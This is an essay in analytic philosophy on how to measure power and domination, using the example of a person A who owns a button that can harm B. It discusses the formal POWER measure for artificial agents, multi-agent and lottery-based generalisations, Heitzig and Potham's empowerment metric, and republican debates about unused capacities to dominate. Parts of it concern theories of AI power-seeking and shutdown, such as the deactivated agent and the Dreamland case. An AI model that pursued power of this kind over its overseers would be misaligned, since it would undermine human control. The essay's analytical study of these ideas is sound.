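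The difficulty for the menu approach is how to interpret "any preference that i might have". Basteck and Lojkine take the set of possible preferences as given. If we include everything that anyone might want, an owner of the button who could never want to press it has the same three-outcome menu as every other version of A. If we include only what she herself could come to want, her menu contains a single outcome, in which B refuses and nobody gets hurt. She then has no power over B, whereas an owner with even the faintest possibility of wanting to press the button has as large a menu as the most vindictive owner.

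Napel and Widgrén would avoid this jump by weighting each possible preference, so that an owner's power falls gradually as she becomes less likely to want to press the button. This works well for phobias that shade into aversions. But it would also reduce the power of the peaceable A, who is able to press the button but unlikely to want to, and Braham and Holler would object that we had again mistaken an unwilling person for an unable one.

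## Averaging over possible goals

We can score an agent's position by weighting the preferences she might have and averaging how well she could do under each. This score reflects how much the available outcomes would be worth to her, whereas a menu only lists them. Having a single number is convenient for measuring what a button adds to the position of someone whose goals we don't know, but the weights are hard to justify.

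### The definition of POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a measure of this kind for artificial agents, called POWER in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step between a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines how likely each state is to come next. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent receives for each step it spends there. This function serves as a utility function, so different reward functions represent different goals.

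Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes the definition like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in now.
- γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1.
- R is a random reward function, whose distribution the theorist has to supply, and R(s) is the reward for being in s.
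- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward that an agent with goal R would collect from s onwards if she always did what was best for R.
- E is the average over all the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets her present reward whatever she does next. A reward of 1 on every later step would add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns that total back into 1, so POWER is a kind of average reward per step.

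Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of k final states and must then stay there. The rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. She will choose the state with the highest reward, so her POWER is the average value of the highest of the k rewards. The probability that all k are below x is x^k, and integrating 1 − x^k from 0 to 1 gives an average of k/(k + 1). Her POWER is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three and 0.99 with ninety-nine.

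An agent with only one possible future scores 1/2 rather than 0, because a future she can't influence may still happen to suit her. Yet Turner and colleagues themselves say that a deactivated agent has no power. The strategic power index corrects for this kind of luck by comparing each player with an outsider who has no say. We could do the same here by subtracting 1/2, so an agent choosing between two final states would score 1/6.

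### Waiting, and counting the same thing twice

Having to wait for options lowers a position's POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one position offers two final states immediately, and another offers three after a delay of one step. The first has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 1/2 + γ/4, so the second is higher only if γ is above 2/3.

This matters for an objection from internet forums. Every decision closes off some possibilities, so a measure based on options seems to make babies more powerful than adults. Suppose a baby has to wait 20 years before choosing among 99 final states, while an adult can choose between two now. With γ = 0.9 per year, the baby scores about 0.56 and the adult 0.67. With γ = 0.99, the baby scores about 0.90 and the adult still 0.67. So the definition can rank the adult higher, but only if we discount the future quite steeply, and it is odd for our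 view of a baby's power to depend on that.

The score also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states that she can move around in but never leave. There she only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states with independent rewards, her POWER inside it is 0.99, compared with 1/2 for the single state. Thorstad uses the case against an argument about how agents will behave, but it counts equally against POWER as a measure of power.

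Any sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, so their rewards should not be independent. But this means that the distribution must already contain a judgement about which differences between states matter. The button raises the same problem. If A can either press it or leave it alone, she has two options and scores 2/3. If we also distinguish pressing with the left thumb from pressing with the right, she has three options and scores 3/4, even though drawing this distinction does not make her more powerful.

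### Several agents

How well someone can do usually depends on other people. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos gives the example of a team project. You will do very well if your teammates carry out all your wishes and very badly if they sabotage you, and most teams are somewhere in between.

Stavrianos therefore holds the other players' strategies fixed. For each goal a player might have, we find the action that would serve it best, given those strategies, and then average over the goals:

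POWER = E[max u(t, a, σ)]

Here t is the player's goal, a is her action, σ is the others' strategies and u is her expected reward. We take the maximum over her actions and the average over her goals. Turner, who supervised the project, explains in a comment that he first considered assuming that everyone else would choose the strategies worst for her goal, whatever it was. That would have measured what she could guarantee, as effectivity does, whereas holding the strategies fixed measures what she could get given how the others actually play.

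Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER scores add up to at least that total. The two sums are equal if and only if every player is already making the best response to the others, which leaves no mistakes to exploit. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 if the coins match while the other wins 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the matching player gets 1, and the other gets 0 but could get 1 by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, so their scores add up to 2, though only one of them can win. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2, so the scores add up to 1.

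One commenter found this rather obvious and pointed out that we now have to work out what the other players will do. The second complaint is more serious. In the button game, B refuses to pay the peaceable A. If we hold his refusal fixed while varying her goals, no version of her gets any money. B does pay the retaliatory A, and if we hold that fixed, every version of her has 3 before she decides whether to press. The retaliatory A therefore has more POWER, even though we averaged over the same goals and gave both the same button, because B's strategy depends on A's actual preferences.

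This is not a problem if B cannot tell what A wants, because he would then treat every version of her the same way. If he can tell, we are crediting a peaceable A with money that B would have paid only to a retaliatory A.

Critics have used bargaining to make a related point. Suppose a seller would accept $5,000 or more for a car, and a buyer would pay up to $10,000. If the buyer can publicly bind himself to pay no more than $5,000, he loses options but gets a better deal. Losing an option can never raise the buyer's score while we hold the seller's strategy fixed, so the gain depends on letting the seller respond. Turner acknowledges that moving first in this way gives a player a kind of power, but leaves it outside the definition.

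### Goals the agent will never have

Forum critics have objected to averaging over goals the agent doesn't have and never will. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an artificial agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose its makers built it to be superb at this and useless for anything else. Its average score across possible goals might be low, though anyone in its way would call it powerful.

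We could avoid this by considering only the agent's actual goal. But then we would be measuring how well the agent gets what it wants, and the version of A who wants only that nobody gets hurt would again score as high without her button as with it.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to arguments that predict an agent's behaviour by shuffling the rewards of different states. An agent acts on the values she has, so the fact that most rearrangements of those values would favour something else tells us little about her. This objection is strong against a prediction but weaker against a measure of power, which need not predict anything. Still, it does suggest that POWER describes a position rather than the particular agent who occupies it.

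Sometimes we want to know how much power a position gives across many possible goals. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent who receives tasks from time to time, drawn from a known distribution, and has free time between them. She should use that time to move to wherever she will do best on average. Averaging needs no further justification here because she will actually have those goals. The same reasoning applies to a public office that many different people will hold.

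### Comparing positions without weights

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proposes orderings of power that need no distribution over goals. Position A gives an agent at least as much power as position B if she could choose in A every lottery she could choose in B, and strictly more if she could also choose others. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

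Someone who owns the button can set the probability of harm to B anywhere from 0 to 1, whereas someone without it can only set it at 0. Every owner therefore has more power than she would without the button, whether she is peaceable, destructive or retaliatory.

A stricter ordering requires the larger set of lotteries to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that any agent who cares at all about the outcome gains something from the larger set. The button fails this test because someone who wants B to be safe gains nothing from being able to harm him. Tarsney suggests that money or energy might come closer to passing, since they help with many aims.

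The remaining two orderings, one using the simple test and the other the strict test, relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets. Suppose one person can harm B or do nothing, and another can cure C or do nothing. Neither can choose all the other's lotteries. But if we swap the labels "B harmed" and "C cured", the sets are identical, so the two people have equal power. This seems right for an account on which power does not depend on what it can be used for.

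Without weights, many pairs of positions have no ranking. An example adapted from Tarsney has four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, she can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility if she can rule one out | Expected utility if she can favour one |
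|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent who is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the agent who is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney considers getting a single answer by averaging, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give to that set. In this example both positions score 31/48, so they tie even though each agent prefers one of them.

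Tarsney proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose we know only that an agent's goals come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences and gives no weight to complete indifference. Then no ranking that compares every pair of positions can guarantee, for every such distribution, that she is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position in a pair as the lower-ranked one.

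These orderings also take other people's dispositions as given. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. This fairly describes what each could bring about, but it shows that one person's power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's.

### Human power in bits

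Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that a robot could use to increase people's power without guessing what they want. A goal is simply an event that a person might try to bring about. If V(g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g if she had it, her power in bits is:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all her possible goals. The parameter ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more, and 2 is a natural choice. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

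Computing POWER requires putting rewards for different goals on a common scale before averaging them. Otherwise, an agent who cared ten times as much about everything would count ten times as much. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem because their V(g) is a probability and therefore always lies between 0 and 1, but they still have to decide which events to include.

Their measure also allows for people's limitations. Part of the time, a person follows habits or social norms. The rest of the time she chooses among her options, and better options are more likely but not certain to win. Suppose she has k options, each of which achieves a different goal, and is eleven times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular one of the others. Taking ζ = 2, and leaving habits aside, we get:

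| Options | Chance that she gets what she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 |

She does best with ten options. With a hundred, she makes so many mistakes that she has no more power than someone with no choice. POWER is calculated as if choices were perfect, so the longer list would always score higher.

Heitzig and Potham separate what a person expects others to do from what they will probably do. The robot uses her expectations to predict her actions, and its own best estimate of others' behaviour to predict the results. If she wrongly believes that a shopkeeper will turn her away, she won't go to the shop, and she gets a low score for buying bread even though he would have served her. To estimate her chances, the robot averages over the goals other people might have.

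In the case of A's button, her possible goals are "B is harmed" and "B is unharmed". Without the button she can achieve only the second, so she has 0 bits of power. With it she can achieve either, so she has 1 bit, whatever she actually wants. But if habit stops her from pressing it half the time when her goal is to harm B, her power falls to log₂(1 + 1/4), or about 0.32 bits. If habit always stops her, her power falls to 0. An ingrained habit of restraint therefore removes her power, but a mere lack of desire to harm B does not. We have to decide which of these the gentle owner has.

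Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, defend a later version of the measure with axioms. Under one axiom, neutrality, only the person's chances of achieving her goals matter, not which goals they are. The goal of harming B therefore counts for as much as the goal of curing him. They expect a robot using their measure to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but the reason is that the victims would lose power. A further axiom makes losses count for more when the person losing power has little to begin with.

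B's loss, however, depends on the goals we attribute to A. Suppose B can spend the evening reading or walking unless A harms him. We also include being harmed among his possible goals, because the axioms require every state to satisfy some goal. If A has no button, B has 1 bit. If she has one and presses it in half of the cases we average over, he has log₂(1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4), or about −0.42 bits. If she presses it in 1 per cent of them, he has 0.97 bits. Heitzig and Potham leave the study of how people influence one another's power to later work.

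### What the button is worth

We can isolate the effect of the distribution by leaving out the payment. Suppose A's button would destroy B, and let v be the value to A of B's destruction. She presses the button if v is positive but not if it is negative, so owning it is worth max(v, 0) to her.

| Assumption about v | Average value of the button to A | Chance that she presses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
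| 1% of the weight is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rest is negative | 0.005 | 1/100 |
| Certainly −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainly 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |

With the uniform distribution, half the weight is on positive values, which average 1/2, so the result is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Moving all but 1 per cent of the weight to negative values divides the result by fifty. If we know that v is −1, the button is worth nothing to A, though pressing it would destroy B just as it would in the other two cases.

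The last row shows that the average can also mislead anyone worried about B. An A who would certainly destroy him for a trivial pleasure gets the same score as an A who has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to. This is because the average measures the button's value to A, who may gain little from an act that is disastrous for B.

Even if we claim to know nothing about A, we don't get a unique answer. Turner and colleagues point out that the uniform distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning it spreads the probability as evenly as possible, but we still have to choose what to spread it over. If we spread it evenly over v, the button is worth 1/4. If we instead give "B destroyed" and "B spared" independent uniform rewards, as in the example with k final states, the button raises A's score from 1/2 to 2/3, so it is worth only 1/6. The second value is lower because v is then the difference between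 two random rewards, and small differences are more common than large ones.

The reason for averaging also matters. If we average because we don't know what A wants, the result should change when we find out. Her neighbours may start with 1/4 and end with 0 once they learn that v is −1. But nothing about A has changed, so it would be strange to say that she had lost power. If power is instead defined as the ability to serve many different goals, the result should stay at 1/4 whatever they learn. Ignorance about A then cannot justify the uniform distribution, so its defenders need another reason for choosing it.

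Heitzig and Potham could appeal to fairness, since a neutral measure doesn't let anyone count a person as less powerful because they disapprove of her goals. But they suggest a compromise in which the robot learns what people want and weights their goals accordingly. The more closely the weights matched what people want, the more the robot would resemble an ordinary assistant that tries to satisfy their actual wishes. They also warn that a convenient but inaccurate choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

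A and B have reasons to want different distributions. If a high score means that someone may take A's button away, she will say that people like her almost never want to destroy anybody. B, who wants her to lose it, will prefer the uniform distribution. It would be unwise to let either of them choose the distribution alone.

The best basis for a distribution is evidence about the people who will hold the button. A regulator who licenses many owners could look at how previous owners behaved, but this works badly when the harmful preference is rare. If each owner independently has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to press, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first hundred will. A record of a hundred peaceful owners is therefore weak evidence that the figure is below 1 per cent. After a thousand owners, the chance of seeing no presses would be about 4 in 100,000, so a peaceful record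 would be much stronger evidence, provided that the next owner resembled the previous ones.

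## Whether an unused capacity to harm is power over the person exposed

If a long line of owners never pressed a button, the next owner is less likely to press it. David Hume thought such evidence also bears on whether she has any power. He argues this in *Of property and riches*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* mainly about why people are proud of what they own.

Hume describes an armed enemy who leaves him alone in the street for fear of the magistrate. He contrasts this enemy with a man who can reward or punish him at will, "without any dread of punishment in his turn". Hume attributes "a full power" to the second man and considers himself his subject. He says the only difference we know of between the two is that experience leads us to expect that the enemy will never harm him, while the second man possibly or probably will. Hume concludes that power "has always a reference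 to its exercise, either actual or probable".

This is how Hume thinks people ordinarily understand power. His strict view is that nobody has an ability he doesn't use, and he calls the distinction between a power and its exercise "entirely frivolous". A man who could have hurt Hume but never did therefore had no power to hurt him, though Hume would still have been uneasy beforehand, not knowing what the man would do. The strict view commits what Morriss calls the exercise fallacy. The ordinary view is more plausible, because people can have power before they use it, as long as they might use it.

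Even the ordinary view has trouble with one of Hume's own examples, a miser who has kept his money for forty years without spending any. The miser enjoys his power to buy things, although his record gives him no reason to expect that he ever will buy any. Hume says the miser's imagination makes the pleasures seem nearer than they are. A simpler explanation for his enjoyment is that he knows he could buy things.

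Hume mentions only motives of "interest or safety", and the gentle owner of the destructive device isn't afraid of anyone. But those motives matter in his argument because they let us predict what a person will do. If her neighbours could predict her restraint just as confidently, then by his reasoning she would have no more power over them than the swordsman has over Hume. He might have doubted that they could, since he thought the human will was often "fluctuating and inconstant".

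### The kindly master

The opposing argument comes from republicans, who in this debate are political philosophers inspired by ancient Rome and not members of any party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit led the recent revival of this tradition, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats domination as the primary political evil, mostly by opposing it to freedom. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and lets him do whatever he likes. The argument goes roughly like this:

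1. The master can interfere with the slave's choices whenever he wants, and nobody else will stop him or punish him for it.
2. The slave can therefore do what he wants only as long as the master is willing to let him.
3. Anyone who depends in this way on another person's willingness is subject to that person's will, and this is what domination means.
4. People who live under domination are not free.
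5. Kindness makes the master less likely to interfere, but it doesn't change what he is able to do.
6. So the kind master dominates the slave, and the slave is not free.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, quote an early version of the conclusion from the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Sidney allowed that a cruel master makes servitude more miserable. So the argument implies that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, but not that all slaves are equally badly off.

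Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a less extreme example. An employer could fire employees for speaking for or against the government, but at election time he lets them say what they like. They can speak only because he permits it. Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to live well in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with.

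A can attach a loss of 10 to anything B does. If nobody would punish her for it and the choices are important enough, every version of A dominates B on Pettit's account, including the peaceable one. B doesn't have to know about the button, because people can discover years later that somebody had this kind of power over them. A does have to know about it, because Pettit would say she is not yet able to interfere if she thinks the button is a broken toy.

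The controversial premises are the third and fourth. A critic could accept that the slave depends on his master's willingness and still deny that this alone makes him unfree. Skinner returned to the subject in a 2025 book that identifies freedom with independence. Pettit prefers the old word "independency", because "independence" suggests needing nothing from anyone, whereas he means only independence of other people's wills.

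### Fear and good will

Republicans distinguish Hume's enemy from the kind master because fear of punishment restrains the enemy, while only good will restrains the master. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) shows that Pettit's argument needs what Simpson calls the Externally Controlled Will Requirement: only an external check can stop a power to interfere from being domination. Even moral conviction is not enough, because someone who believes interference is wrong may still interfere out of malice or weakness of will, as Pettit says in a passage Simpson quotes.

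Pettit makes one exception, for internal checks that disable a person as a phobia does. The peaceable A therefore dominates B, but an owner who could not bring herself to press the button does not. This is close to Braham and Holler's treatment of phobias and has the same difficulty of deciding how strong an aversion must be to count as disabling.

Republicans and Hume agree that, in Hume's two examples, the swordsman does not have Hume in his power but the man who can punish without fear does. They have different reasons, though, and they disagree about a master who is reliably kind. The following invented numbers illustrate the difference.

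| Person who might harm B | Chance that he wants to | Chance that he does it if he wants to | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind master with no legal limits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hostile neighbour under effective laws | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |

The neighbour is five times as likely as the master to harm B, so anyone who judges power by the probability of its exercise, as Hume does, will rank the neighbour higher. Republicans rank the master higher, because nothing protects B if the master turns against him. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) deny that this ranking ignores probability. They want to make harm as unlikely as possible in each situation where someone might want to inflict it, however unlikely that situation is. They therefore use the third column of the table, not the fourth.

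But the figures in the third column also depend on what people want. The law deters the neighbour because he would rather not go to prison. If he didn't mind prison, the law would protect B much less, and Hume's magistrate would be no use against a swordsman who didn't mind being hanged. So when we ask what the neighbour would do if he wanted to harm B, we vary his preference about harming B but hold fixed his preference for avoiding punishment.

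Republicans have to hold some preferences fixed. Ingham and Lovett consider a stricter view on which every logically possible preference counts. Sharing a house with a friend might then make you unfree, because he could conceivably want to keep you indoors badly enough to accept a long prison sentence. They reject this view because it would make freedom practically impossible. The distinction between external and internal checks is therefore less clear than examples like iron bars and kindness suggest. The magistrate's threat is an external check, but it stops the swordsman only because he wants to avoid punishment.

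### The gentle giant

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that republicans don't need the premise that an unused power reduces freedom in itself. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* traces their criticism to the claim that a person's freedom now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her later. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree to the extent that the master may change his mind, sell him, or die and leave him to a crueller heir. These dangers were seldom small in real slave societies, so Carter and Kramer can condemn slavery without that premise.

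Kramer tests the republican premise with the example of a gentle giant who could easily subjugate a village but has no wish to, and lives alone. According to Simpson, Kramer says that the giant dominates people without making them less free. Kramer therefore accepts that an unused capacity can be power over others, and denies only that it must make them less free.

Simpson points out that people could still have republican freedom in a world without giants, or with a state strong enough to restrain them, so the example does not show that such freedom is unattainable. It shows only that the republican view has a consequence many people find hard to accept, though a determined republican can accept it.

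Pettit's main answer to the probability view is that if freedom depended on how likely the master was to interfere, a slave could become freer by flattering him. Pettit thinks this is absurd, and that nobody becomes free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". The argument resembles Berlin's point about the contented prisoner.

A defender of the probability view can reply that if the slave has to flatter his master to be allowed out, he is not free to go out without flattering him, and this counts against his freedom. Once he has flattered the master successfully, he can do more than a slave whose master is angry. We may be appalled that he had to flatter his master and still agree that doing so made him freer.

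We also learn little about the giant from ingratiation. If the villagers know he will leave them alone whatever they do, they have nothing to gain by flattering him. Simpson similarly remarks that a slave who knows his master will never interfere has no reason to be obsequious. The ingratiation argument shows that depending on somebody's good will is a burden when that good will is uncertain. Hume would have agreed, since he says that he must be uneasy near anyone who has no strong motive not to injure him. But the argument doesn't show that this dependence is still a burden when the good will is assured.

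In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that people under someone's power have two grounds for concern. One is the chance that the person will use the power, which should worry them less as the chance shrinks. The other is being under the power at all, which remains a concern however small the chance becomes. This states the disagreement clearly, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the villagers have nothing to worry about. Simpson fears that the debate will end in a standoff. "She will not interfere, but she could" inclines us towards the republican view, and "She could interfere, but she will not" inclines us the other way, though both sentences report the same facts.

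### Power, freedom and inferiority

The standoff arises partly because the parties are making claims about different things. Hume's claim about the swordsman is about power, while Kramer's claim about the giant is about freedom, and Kramer concedes that the giant has power. The republican argument starts with a premise about power and reaches a claim about freedom only through its fourth premise. The step from power to freedom matters to liberals too because, as Carter observes, they often wish to condemn certain forms of power for their effects on freedom. But a person could consistently think that the gentle owner has power over her neighbours, that they are as free as they would be without her, and that she does them no wrong.

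In a 2016 article on freedom as independence, Christian List and Laura Valentini agree with republicans that freedom depends on what could happen and not only on what does. But they reject the republican claim that interference does not make people unfree if it is suitably controlled, as under a just law. Ingham and Lovett report that List and Valentini prefer not to sort choices into free and unfree, and look instead at the size and shape of the set of possible worlds in which a person faces no constraint. The gentle owner's device reduces the number of worlds in which her neighbours face no constraint, but this leaves open how much those worlds should matter to them.

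In a 2023 book, the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people object most to standing below somebody else in a social hierarchy. He thinks this, rather than power or freedom as such, is the main complaint about masters and slaves. As Pettit describes the view, one person subordinates another if he has greater power or status and either he uses it, he endorses having it, or the weaker person submits to it out of fear or gratitude. The two must also have a real relationship with each other. Inequalities matter less, or not at all, if they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

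Kolodny can therefore separate two cases that Pettit and Kramer both describe as domination. A kind master who keeps his slave and expects thanks for his kindness subordinates the slave. The giant does not subordinate the villagers, because he neither uses his strength nor enjoys being superior, and they go about their lives without deferring to him. Nor does the gentle owner subordinate her neighbours, who hardly think about her device. These verdicts will seem right to many people who are undecided about whether the villagers are free.

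The weakness of the view is that it makes subordination depend so much on what the two people do and feel. Pettit points out that the stronger person could presumably end it by refusing to use or endorse his power, and the weaker person by refusing to submit. Suppose a neighbour finds papers that would let him enslave a woman who has lived for years as a free person. He puts them in a drawer and tells no one. On Kolodny's account, nobody has subordinated her yet, but she already seems to have a serious complaint against the law, and perhaps against the neighbour for not burning the papers.

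Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Slaves suffer violence, poverty and contempt, and they have no legal rights, so it is hard to tell how much of our reaction to the kindly master is to his unused power. The giant and the gentle owner are better tests, because so little else is wrong in their cases. Our reactions to them are much weaker, which gives some support to Carter, Kramer and Kolodny.

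### What if the others joined forces?

Another objection is that the republican argument proves too much. If an unchecked capacity is enough for domination, it should not matter whether one person has it or several people share it. In game theory terms, a group can be effective for harming someone even if none of its members is. Keith Dowding, the theorist of systematic luck, discussed this in 2011 as "the coalition problem", and Simpson develops it with two cases.

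A slave has three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. In the first case, one master is ready to interfere and the other two refuse. Simpson says that each of the two plainly dominates the slave, because if either changed his mind, he and the willing master could interfere. In the second case, all three masters are benevolent. The slave is safer, since two masters would now have to change their minds, but he still depends on their good will and has reason to keep them friendly. Republicans hold that good will does not remove domination, so Simpson concludes that the three masters dominate him together.

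He gives a more realistic example from rural India. A young Dalit (a member of a caste once called "untouchable") draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He is strong and has a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. An angry Brahmin is looking for somebody to help attack him, so the young man's safety depends on the bystanders. Now suppose that every villager has come to reject the caste system, and the young man draws his water without thinking about danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and a conviction is an internal check.

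If the villagers still dominate him, it is hard to see who could escape domination. Enough people acting together could overpower anyone, including a president or a general. The police can't solve the problem, because police officers could join forces too. Simpson cites Thomas Hobbes, who noted that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting secretly or finding allies.

Republicans might answer that domination requires a single agent whose will decides whether interference happens. Simpson borrows a test from Kolodny that would support them. We imagine that one person wants to interfere, hold everyone else's will fixed as far as possible, and see whether interference follows. In the first case, each of the two reluctant masters could bring about interference by joining the willing one, but when all three are benevolent, no single master could.

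Simpson thinks that this test misses abilities people have only together. He imagines a nuclear launch that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same moment. Together they can surely launch, though none of them can alone. Republicans also need such abilities for their own theory. A state strong enough to protect everyone could dominate everyone, and they say that the people prevent this by standing ready to resist. No individual citizen can overthrow a government, so citizens must have this ability together. Simpson therefore thinks that republican freedom is impossible. If people who could act together have such abilities, everyone is always at the mercy of some group, and if they don't, nobody can control the state.

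He concludes that people can be free even when only other people's self-restraint protects them, and that a free society therefore needs civic virtue. This conclusion is about freedom, but a theorist who uses the capacity account only to measure power has less reason to worry, because a large enough crowd could in fact overpower anybody. But if some group has the capacity to harm each of us, that fact doesn't distinguish B from anyone else. We would also need to ask which group could harm him and how easily it could act.

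### Whether the group could really do it

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who would succeed in harming someone if they acted together do not always have the ability to do so. They imagine a woman who runs through a park every evening. Two of her neighbours each want to attack her, but would succeed only if they acted together. Neither knows what the other wants. They have no plan, and neither dares to raise the subject, because most people would be horrified. Lovett and Pettit say that the two cannot attack her as things stand, even though each would gladly help the other.

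To interfere as a team, people must want to interfere, must all know that they all want to, and must share a plan or a way of making one. Lovett and Pettit call a group a "capable team" if it lacks only the desire, so that if its members came to want to interfere, they would recognise this and know what to do. Such a team dominates people even if it never acts. Their example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers dominate a black customer even on a day when nobody says anything, because they all know that if one of them orders her to leave, the rest will back him up.

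Citizens with a tradition of protest can be a capable team against an abusive government, because each expects others to join in. They are not a capable team against a randomly chosen neighbour, because others would disapprove of anyone who proposed attacking him. Lovett and Pettit can therefore say that the people control the state without dominating each individual. This is a good answer to Simpson's claim that the two abilities must go together.

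The reply works less well for the three benevolent masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that any two of them might easily come to an understanding, and that the slave would then have good reason to fear them. But they say he fears that the masters will gain an ability they don't yet have. So a slave with one kind master is dominated, but a slave with three kind masters may not be, if they have never discussed what they might do to him. It is hard to believe that one conversation could make this difference. The reply also weakens Pettit's argument about ingratiation, because the second slave has reason to flatter his masters even though they do not dominate him.

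In 2026, Pettit again defends the distinction between actual domination, where an existing agent can interfere with you, and a risk of domination, where such an agent may come into being but does not yet exist. Kolodny has objected that a group's ignorance of its own strength hardly counts as an external constraint, and that its members are likely to discover that strength. Pettit accepts that they may, but says that domination is then likely to arise and has not yet arisen.

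Ingham and Lovett use a game to make the reply more precise. Suppose two people would each gain 5 if they stopped B from doing something, each would lose 1 by joining the attempt, and the attempt succeeds only if both join. The numbers are illustrative, and the first number in each pair is the first person's gain.

| | Second person joins | Second person stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First person joins | 4, 4 | −1, 0 |
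| First person stays out | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each person does better to join if they expect the other to join, since that brings 4 rather than 0, and to stay out if they expect the other to stay out, since joining alone loses 1. Both joining and both staying out are therefore stable, and both staying out remains stable even if we raise the gain from 5 to 5,000. Ingham and Lovett say that people who are both staying out have no real ability to stop B, because they would fail to act however much they wanted to stop him, a problem that cannot arise with a single person.

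They apply this to the well. Suppose that everyone in the village believes that everyone else has rejected caste. A villager who secretly changed his mind would expect no help and would do nothing, so the young man would be safe even if all the villagers secretly changed their minds. But if the villagers generally believe that people will join in enforcing caste rules, those present can interfere if they want to. Ingham and Lovett say that these people dominate him even if they have rejected caste themselves.

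This version of the capacity account therefore depends on expectations. The villagers have the same strength and private wishes in both cases, and differ only in what they believe about one another. We still find out what they can do by imagining that they wanted something else, so their actual wishes do not directly determine their power. But the game form leaves out what people believe, so a theorist who knows only the game form cannot say whether the group has the ability that Ingham and Lovett care about.

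### When we can ignore a possible wish

Ingham and Lovett bring in expectations a second time to explain why the law frees you from domination by your housemate but a master's kindness does not free a slave. They use "type" to mean a set of preferences an agent might have. A dominates B if A can frustrate B's choice and we cannot ignore the types of A who would do so. We can ignore a group of types if making it common knowledge that A isn't one of them would make no practical difference. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

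Everyone already acts as if your housemate would not go to prison to keep you indoors, so learning that this is true would change nobody's behaviour. But a slave might stop flattering his owner if it became common knowledge that the owner would never choose to interfere. We therefore can't ignore the type of owner who would interfere, even if the actual owner is kind.

Ingham and Lovett also discuss a wife under traditional family law, whose husband can forbid her to take a job. She may be certain that he never would, but employers who don't know this may not try to recruit her. Even if they do know, she may not realise that they do, and so may see no point in training for a career. This is the most persuasive example in the debate of how an unused power can do damage, and a measure based only on the chance of interference would miss that damage.

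In the button example, B knows that A is peaceable. If this is common knowledge, however, the definition surprisingly implies that A does not dominate B. Announcing that A is peaceable would change nothing, so we can ignore the types of A who would press the button. By the same reasoning, a master does not dominate his slave if his kindness is already common knowledge. Ingham and Lovett say that the benevolent master does dominate the slave, given background assumptions about their relationship. One of those assumptions must be that people are not completely sure that he is kind.

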